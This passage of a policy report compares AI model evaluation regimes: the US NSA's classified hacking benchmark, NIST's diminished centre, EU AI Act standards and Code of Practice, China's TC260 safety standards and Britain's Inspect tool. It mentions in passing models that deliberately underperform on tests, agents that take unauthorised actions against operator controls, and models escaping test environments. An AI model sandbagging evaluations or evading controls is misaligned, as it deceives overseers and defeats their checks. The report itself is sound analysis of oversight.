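The June events also make the framework less voluntary than clause (c) implies. A developer may refuse to submit a model, but it now knows that Commerce can restrict the model by other means. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects further pressure from customers and courts, who may come to see participation as the normal standard of care if most developers take part.

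### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The benchmark and threshold are classified, but the framework is not, and the order does not require anyone to keep it secret. A White House official said the framework's unclassified status did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

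Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The text does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit a version close to the planned release.

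Companies could not scan or photograph the final document, so they have to rely on memory. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". A company that spends months developing a model might reasonably want a more precise definition.

The framework excludes open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, which lets other people run the model themselves and remove its safeguards. The weights cannot be recalled afterwards, so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Industrial advantage explains the exclusion better than security does. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants people around the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A government review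 could slow the release of American open models, though admittedly testing them would do nothing about Chinese ones.

It is also hard to know who takes part. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all models but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and no public version was known in early December.

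Axios found that the framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public. In October the NSA, CISA and NIST's centre issued their voluntary incident practices, which at least define what to report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The practices use a separate term for near misses. They include notifying the government, but this does not replace a public record.

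The White House also set deadlines for the accord that six companies signed in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors cannot check a model against the NSA's threshold unless the NSA shares it with them.

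### How far NIST's centre lost influence

The order reduced NIST to an adviser, but the centre's troubles began earlier. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June, days after the order according to Tech Policy Press, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Senator Budd asked about this in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

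Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre, whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

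The British government spends far more on its AI Security Institute than the US government spends on the American centre. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counts only the American centre's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer counts $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute has more than three times the staff, so its funding per employee is up to twice the American centre's.

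OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. This suggests that the centre found fewer, though it may have reported its findings privately.

The centre can fairly be called "sidelined" in decisions about releases, but not in all its work. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models, and it was reportedly going to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. It worked with the NSA on the incident practices, and in November NIST published its draft on uplift studies. The centre still writes methods for general use, but it no longer publicly reports how particular models performed.

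Congress could restore some of the centre's position by passing the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a basis in law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A legal basis would make the centre harder to dismantle, but would not oblige the NSA to follow its advice.

### The argument for secret tests

One argument for keeping benchmarks secret is that developers who know the tasks can train a model on them, which raises the score faster than the model's real ability. Something similar happened with Europe's old fuel consumption test, where official results improved faster than fuel economy on the road. Another argument is that publishing a benchmark could help attackers, because a realistic hacking test contains working methods of attack, some of which may exploit flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

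Both are good arguments for hiding the tasks. They are much weaker for other parts of the scheme.

| What the government could publish | Would it help a developer train for the test? | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Yes | Yes |
| General method, such as time limits and number of attempts | A little | Hardly |
| Threshold | Somewhat, if the developer can estimate its own score | Hardly |
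| Scores of released models | No | Somewhat, by showing which model to use |
| The voluntary framework | No | No |

Deciding whether to classify the threshold is difficult because a developer that knew it could aim just below it. The government would get what it wanted if the developer did this by making the model worse at hacking, but it would be misled if the model kept its ability and only underperformed during the test. Keeping the tasks secret makes both kinds of adjustment harder, even if the threshold is public.

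The argument that classification stops developers from training models for the test is also weak because developers, the only people who can do this, are among the few with whom the agencies may share the classified assessments. Academics without access and members of the public learn nothing about the test, although they are less of a threat to it. Restricting access in this way makes very little sense unless the agencies are more worried about attackers than about cheating.

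A test can also be private without being classified. Kelley reported that NIST's new evaluation platform grades models on private data. If a test is classified, only people with security clearance can review it. That may be necessary if the NSA uses software flaws that only it knows about, but probably not for every task.

### The argument against them

Ropes & Gray objects that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that nobody can comment on the criteria as they could on an ordinary federal standard. It also says foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American spy agency. Tech Policy Press adds that decisions are hard to contest when the reasons are secret. Developers can stay out of the voluntary programme, but section 3 gives them no way to refuse or appeal the "covered" label.

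The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on who checks the result. Its objection runs as follows:

1. The NSA's director sets the standard.
2. The same director decides whether a model meets it.
3. No outside party with the necessary expertise can check either decision.
4. Mistakes may therefore go unnoticed, and people have less reason to trust the result.

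A configuration error in a test could let a model avoid the designation, and no outsider could find the error. Suppose a test has 40 practice machines and a threshold of 50%, but the error makes six of the machines impossible to break into. A model that breaks into 18 of the other 34 has succeeded on 53% of the working machines, but its official score is 18 out of 40, or 45%.

The third premise is somewhat too strong, since the director must consult experts at CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, though they can only advise. The history of the NSA's other standards also supports the objection. The NSA wrote and ran the Orange Book tests, but companies could at least read the text when they disputed its interpretation. Outside researchers found the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the algorithm.

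The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other government agency, but it also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems as part of its work, so a model that is good at hacking may be useful to it, and a low threshold would give it early access to more models. This is a reason for someone outside the agency to review the figures, though it does not show that the director will set the threshold too low.

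Agencies can sometimes publish a conclusion without the dangerous details. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA jointly stated that AI developers had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not identify the affected systems. They could report on tested models similarly. But a bank reading the December statement cannot tell whether its own systems are affected, so it has to take the reassurance on trust.

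### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the test classified and bringing in assessors with security clearance from federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. It suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

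Such centres do not rely on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also have secure buildings and qualified staff, which partly answers the objection that another layer of review would cost too much. Time is a bigger problem, as the government has at most 30 days with each model. Assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives, and in the example above they would have found the six broken machines this way.

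The proposal does less to make the assessors independent of the NSA. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, would choose them. MITRE staff also helped write the Orange Book, and evaluators from government research contractors helped apply it, but disputes over its meaning continued. The assessors would be more independent if another agency chose and paid them and they sent their reports to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

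The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". Publishing these criteria would be easier, because a list of qualifications reveals no methods of attack. It would also matter commercially, because a bank or software company with early access to a powerful model can find and fix its own weaknesses before its competitors can. At present, a company the government turns down cannot find out which requirement it failed to meet.

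## Evaluation rules under the EU AI Act

Executive Order 14409 asks American developers to voluntarily submit their models for testing. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, makes testing a legal duty but leaves most of the details of how to test to other documents. It uses a different kind of document for each of the two groups of AI it regulates most closely.

The EU AI Act's evaluation rules cover two groups of AI. The first is "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's web overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams, decides who gets a loan or helps a robot perform surgery. The second is general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable of the models that can do many different tasks.

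| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Mainly what people use the system for | The model's capabilities |
| Who writes the technical detail | A committee of two private standards bodies | Independent experts working under the Commission's AI Office |
| Type of document | Harmonised standards | A Code of Practice |
| Legal benefit of following it | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without that presumption |
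| When the duties begin | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

### The standardisation request

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC founded a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

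The request covers training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 had 23 months to write the standards. The European Commission notes in the revised request that the first one supported a proposal for a regulation, so JTC 21 had to start from a bill. The final text of the regulation appeared only nine months before the standards were due.

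In February 2025, two months before a deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Commission described these findings a year later in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. The Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management because it has a different overall objective and defines risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to 2% of good applicants, the bank may see only a small risk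 to its profits, but under the Act the risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is to the people refused.

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards also requires them to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, with tests that are reproducible and can show compliance objectively. NIST's AI 800-2 would probably not meet these requirements, because it lets evaluators choose the benchmark, the prompts and the number of attempts. Settling those choices for every kind of high-risk system is a much harder task for a committee than listing them.

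The checklist comes from product law and does not always suit AI. Under it, for example, requirements should cover the product, not the company's competence or resources. But a quality management standard has to cover the company, and the Act calls for such a standard.

### EN 18286:2026

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to be cited in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the citation, in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act.

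Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written procedures for designing and testing the system, handling data, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents, and to state who is responsible for what. EN 18286, the standard that supports this article, is therefore a process and management standard and does not specify capability tests. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can use it to show that it has a testing procedure and that somebody is in charge of it. The standards on accuracy deal with how often the software may reject a good candidate.

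According to the European Parliament, the other requested standards were still in development in late October. They include those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are the most likely to contain test methods. So the committee finished a standard on how to organise testing before it had agreed on the tests. That order is understandable, because a company that makes surgical robots and one that marks exams can share a management procedure more easily than a test.

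At a press conference on 24 November, China's market regulator said the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI that was developed under Chinese leadership, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. The regulator called the standard an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements. But adopting a standard is a separate step from citing it in the Official Journal, and only citation gives the presumption of conformity.

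### Why the high-risk duties moved

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act's general wording required and then prove they had met it. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI package. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026.

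The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, as Mondaq explains. The duties for AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus cites the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another was that member states were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

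Without the delay, companies would have had to comply 11 weeks before the Commission cited even the quality management standard. They now have more than 13 months to implement it.

But the episode also shows how much a private committee can influence a law without intending to. In 2024, Parliament and the member states chose the date, and they later gave it up partly because JTC 21 was late. Companies that send experts to the committee may benefit from a postponement, so some of the people writing the standards have little reason to hurry. This is a weakness in the arrangement even if nobody delayed the work on purpose.

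The Commission first proposed that the duties begin some months after it declared the standards ready, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty about when they must comply but less about how, because the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are late again.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work. The board that oversees their standards programme adopted two decisions in 2025 to support JTC 21, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

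### Common specifications

The Commission has a fallback if the standards do not arrive. Under Article 41 of the Act it can write "common specifications" itself, if two conditions hold:

1. It has asked for a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, failed to follow the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights.
2. It has not cited a harmonised standard for the requirement in question, and does not expect to do so within a reasonable period.

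The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadlines, which meets the condition about them. It is harder to say whether a standard is likely within a "reasonable period", a term the Act does not define. The option is no longer available for quality management because the Commission has cited EN 18286.

A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but departing from it is harder because the provider must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Before adopting a common specification, the Commission would need the support of a committee of member states.

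In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that standards bodies reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and that it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission also had a practical reason for caution, since reviewing the drafts had occupied a dozen officials and writing replacements would require far more technical work.

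The main argument for common specifications is accountability. Voters can hold the Commission and the member states responsible for a bad specification, at least indirectly, but it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a committee's compromise. The threat of a government text may also encourage a slow committee to agree, if it believes the Commission could produce one. The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 on European standardisation would clarify when it can use common specifications in general, which might make the threat more credible.

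### What the Code of Practice requires of evaluations

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect before standards for them were ready. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach this figure in about 29 days. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

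Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. No harmonised standard contains such protocols, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications only after such a request, so it cannot write those either. It points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

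Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and more than a thousand participants could comment before the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign the chapter must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

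The chapter's rules on evaluations cover much of the ground that AI 800-2 does, but signatories commit themselves to following them:

- Evaluations have to be scientifically rigorous. The results should be reproducible, measure what they claim to measure and hold outside the test.
- Testers have to try to bring out everything the model can do. The effort should match what a realistic attacker could manage, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.
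- Testers need enough time, computing power and access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards where this is appropriate.
- Besides testing for known dangers, they have to explore the model's behaviour more openly in order to find unexpected ones.
- Independent outside evaluators have to take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

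The exception for a lack of qualified evaluators is sensible while there are few of them, but it makes independent evaluation depend on the developer's own search. Like AI 800-2, the chapter also does not specify which benchmark to use or how many attempts to allow, so two developers' scores may not be comparable, although each would have to document its method for the AI Office.

The Code also includes a commitment under which a developer must assign four tasks within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The aim is presumably to ensure that the person who wants to release a model is not the only one judging whether it is safe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares the Code with practice in other safety-critical industries.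 It finds that this division of tasks is what most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist.

### Developers set their own risk thresholds

The Code requires each developer to define "risk tiers" for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and describe mainly what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The developer explains in a written framework why its limits are appropriate and leaves a safety margin for errors in the evaluation. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

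The developer sets the threshold and runs most of the tests. Suppose one company requires further safeguards before release if a model can break into half the machines in a hacking test, and another company sets the limit at 80%. A model that breaks into 65% would need more safeguards only at the first company. Both companies might be following the Code, if each can justify its limit.

There are good arguments for letting developers choose their own thresholds. Nobody yet knows which score on a hacking test corresponds to a given amount of real damage, and a threshold fixed in 2025 might have been useless a year later. Developers also know their own models best. The objection is that they have an incentive to choose lenient thresholds, because a strict one, like the thorough test in the earlier example, costs them money and mostly protects other people.

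The AI Office provides some check on this, because it receives companies' frameworks and their reports on each model. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, demand further safeguards and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. NIST's centre has no such powers. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure for the threshold, so an official who thinks 80% is too high would have to show that the company's reasoning was poor.

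Signing the Code is voluntary. When it appeared in 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The European Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard would add a presumption of conformity, so even a developer that follows the whole Code has weaker legal protection than a maker of exam-marking software that follows a cited standard.

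The Omnibus did not delay any of these duties, and it extended the AI Office's responsibilities to certain AI systems that use general-purpose models and to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. A company with sales of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could face penalties of up to €5 million a day.

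### Who sits on the committee

A harmonised standard on AI may have to settle questions that are not purely technical. Suppose that software for sorting job applications invites 30% of male applicants to an interview and 24% of equally qualified women. An engineer can measure the difference, but whether it is small enough is a judgement about fairness. If a committee writes a limit into a standard, it makes that judgement for most companies in Europe.

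Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that big technology companies dominate JTC 21. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions to the Commission. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she agreed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about protecting people's safety and fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC had argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the standards system was poorly equipped to deal with AI's risks to consumers.

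The Commission replied that more than half of JTC 21's experts are academics, independents or people from civil society and public authorities. This figure comes from a questionnaire that one of the committee's groups sent out in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many experts answered or whom the "independents" work for. For this reason, Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the list of members shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

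Head counts are in any case a poor measure of influence, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on a standard can do more than a volunteer who attends a monthly meeting. The EU tries to compensate for this with grants to four organisations:

| Organisation | Interests it represents | Average EU funding a year, for all standards work | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on quality management and risk management |
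| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

These organisations have a real part in the work, and a representative of small companies led the group that produced EN 18286. But the total of about €4.2 million has to cover every subject from toys to lifts, and the Commission accepts that the length and cost of the process are still an obstacle for these organisations.

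The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that writing technical requirements takes people who know the technology and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It rejected the suggestion that JTC 21 should follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but it doesn't justify keeping their interests secret, since requiring experts to publish the name of their employer would exclude nobody.

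### Access to the standards and to the drafts

The European courts had changed the legal status of harmonised standards before this dispute. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". On 5 March 2024, it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The case concerned a request to the Commission by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of toy safety standards.

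The Commission had seemed to take a narrower view of its duties on AI. In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory about CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it "is not responsible for the content they produce". The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, because the letter went on to mention its power to endorse or reject finished standards. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the result, but not for the technical content.

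The Commission monitors JTC 21's work fairly closely. Seven officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law, comment on drafts and warn the committee early if a draft is unlikely to pass, but they do not vote or write the text. The Commission will also use its own staff for the final review, although in other fields it has often relied on outside consultants. This should prevent the late surprises that were common under the consultants, but officials may end up judging a text that they or their close colleagues helped to shape.

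The two sides disagree most about access to documents from the drafting stage, such as minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues as follows:

1. A harmonised standard has legal effects only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.
2. Drafts, minutes and agendas are therefore not part of EU law, and the 2024 judgment does not apply to them.
3. Releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.
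4. Without an overriding public interest, the Commission has to refuse access.

The premise about legal effects is sound, but the public might have some other strong interest in the drafts. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on this. The commercial argument also seems stronger for drafts than for a list of names, because a draft might compete with the finished standard and a list of names would not.

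Another reason the Commission gave for refusing a request for the documents in August 2025 was that it did not receive the minutes directly and held nothing showing the experts' affiliations. Yet several of its officials can read the minutes in JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. The EU's access rules apply to documents that an institution holds, so the public cannot use those rules to obtain minutes left on another organisation's platform.

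CEN and CENELEC answered that they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than about other standards. They mentioned a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which then had about 500 subscribers. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body before the members vote. But CEN and CENELEC's internal rules keep working documents inside the organisations, and under their code of conduct participants should not reveal who took part in a discussion without consent. Confidentiality can help experts compromise, since an engineer may concede a point more readily if her employer's competitors cannot quote her. It also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a company argued for a limit that its own product met.

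On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that AI standards are developed more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission, which regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those bodies. But the Commission already attaches conditions to its standardisation requests. The one on AI requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The Commission could also require them to publish experts' employers, although they could reject the request. This would be easier to introduce in a request for standards on general-purpose models, if the Commission ever issues one, than in JTC 21's current work, because no experts would yet have joined on the understanding that their names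 would stay private.

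## Evaluation standards in China, in Britain and among AI safety institutes

China's main safety standard for generative AI lists about 40 organisations that drafted it and names the people who did most of the work. Outsiders cannot easily learn as much about who drafted the EU's AI standards. But the committee responsible for the Chinese standard belongs to the state, and it sets both the test and the pass mark.

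### The Chinese test and its pass mark

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is part of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). In April 2025, SAC and the country's market regulator, SAMR, issued TC260's standard GB/T 45654-2025 for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (SAMR and SAC, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included state research institutes, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, universities, and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei.

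The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the political system or promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice. The tests work as follows:

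| What the tester checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the others | 1,000 questions for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks in each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
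| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions, with at least 20 on each topic | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The two refusal tests are designed to counter each other. A developer could avoid most prohibited content by making the model refuse everything, but the model would then fail the third test, which includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

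Developers also may not train a model on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items from the training data should pass human review, and at least 98% of a larger sample should pass a software check.

The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on data sources are requirements in the main text. The sizes of the question banks and samples, and the refusal rates, are in an appendix marked "for reference". A provider could therefore use another method but would still need to reach 90%.

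A model can fail every question on one risk and still have a high average score. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism. A model that gave a prohibited answer to all 50 and handled the rest perfectly would score about 97.5%. If it also answered all 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500 questions it should refuse, its refusal rate would be about 96%. It would usually pass both tests. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, although 20 questions are too few to measure a rate precisely.

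The committee also lets others write the test questions, so a bank of easy questions could meet every rule about size and coverage and still produce a higher score than a hard one. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of safety questions to improve the model and then test it again, but does not clearly require them to keep those questions out of the final test. NIST's private test data protect better against this. The Chinese appendix relies on updating the bank at least once a month.

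### From recommended standard to registration

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it gets its force from the registration of AI services. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file with the authorities. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the predecessor of the national standard, providers were to assess their services by its methods and submit the report when they filed. According to its introduction, the 2025 standard supports filing, registration and testing.

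A company that wants to launch a chatbot tests it against a pass mark set by the state and submits the result to a regulator that can refuse the filing. The state also writes the test, but the provider does much of the testing. Like the standard in the Danish agency's example, this one is voluntary but companies can hardly avoid it. Here the pressure comes from a government office rather than from distributors.

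CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated SAMR and SAC's text, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and the rapid release of new models. The standard applies only to services for the public, so it does not cover models that companies use internally. It also has little effect on someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model and runs it without the service's filters.

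### Prohibited content and dangerous capabilities

None of the tests in GB/T 45654 measures a dangerous capability. A checker reads the model's answers for prohibited content. Instructions for making a weapon would presumably count, since the list includes anything the law forbids. The standard has no equivalent of the 40 practice machines, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could pass as long as its answers were acceptable.

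The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or score for any of these risks. The 2025 standard has more official status but is narrower, because it omits this passage.

In September 2025, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework proposes keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training and discusses loss of human control. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks it could preview technical standards.

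Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is starting to improve itself and might develop faster than humans can foresee and control. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

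In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI security, WG9, under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by Europe's standards expert in China, counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Foreign companies therefore have a place in the drafting that they lacked when China drafted WAPI, though membership does not show how much influence they have. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the group had 16 proposed national standards to discuss by its second meeting, in May.

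Two of the new projects are for mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate human companions, and the group's leaders expected its approval in April 2027. The other covers AI agents, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is leading the draft. It would require developers to control which tools and permissions an agent can use, have a person intervene in high-risk operations, keep logs, and be able to shut the agent down in an emergency. SESEC reports objections that nobody has clearly defined an "agent", that the technology is immature, and that early rules could hinder innovation.

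The agent standard comes closer to the risks that worry Western institutes. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* quotes Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, who called for vigilance over models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. However, the planned requirements cover safeguards that would help contain a capable agent without measuring how capable it is.

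Other drafts classify risks, including one from July 2026 that sorts AI applications into five levels of security risk, with the strictest applicable rule deciding the level, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on agents that proposed eight further standards, some of them on testing and evaluation. China has so far been quicker to list dangerous capabilities than to publish tests for them. Its agencies may have classified tests, as the NSA does, but foreign observers would have no way of knowing.

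### Inspect and Britain's influence without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute can neither compel a developer to hand over a model nor stop a release. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. Araujo and colleagues credit the institute with the idea that other countries' institutes copied. The government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

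Much of the institute's influence on testing comes from Inspect, a program for running evaluations that it released in May 2024. Anyone may use it and change its code. An evaluator supplies the tasks, a "solver" and a "scorer". In the hacking test, the tasks would be the 40 practice machines. The solver would contain the prompt and give the model its command line, and the scorer would check whether the model had returned the secret line of text.

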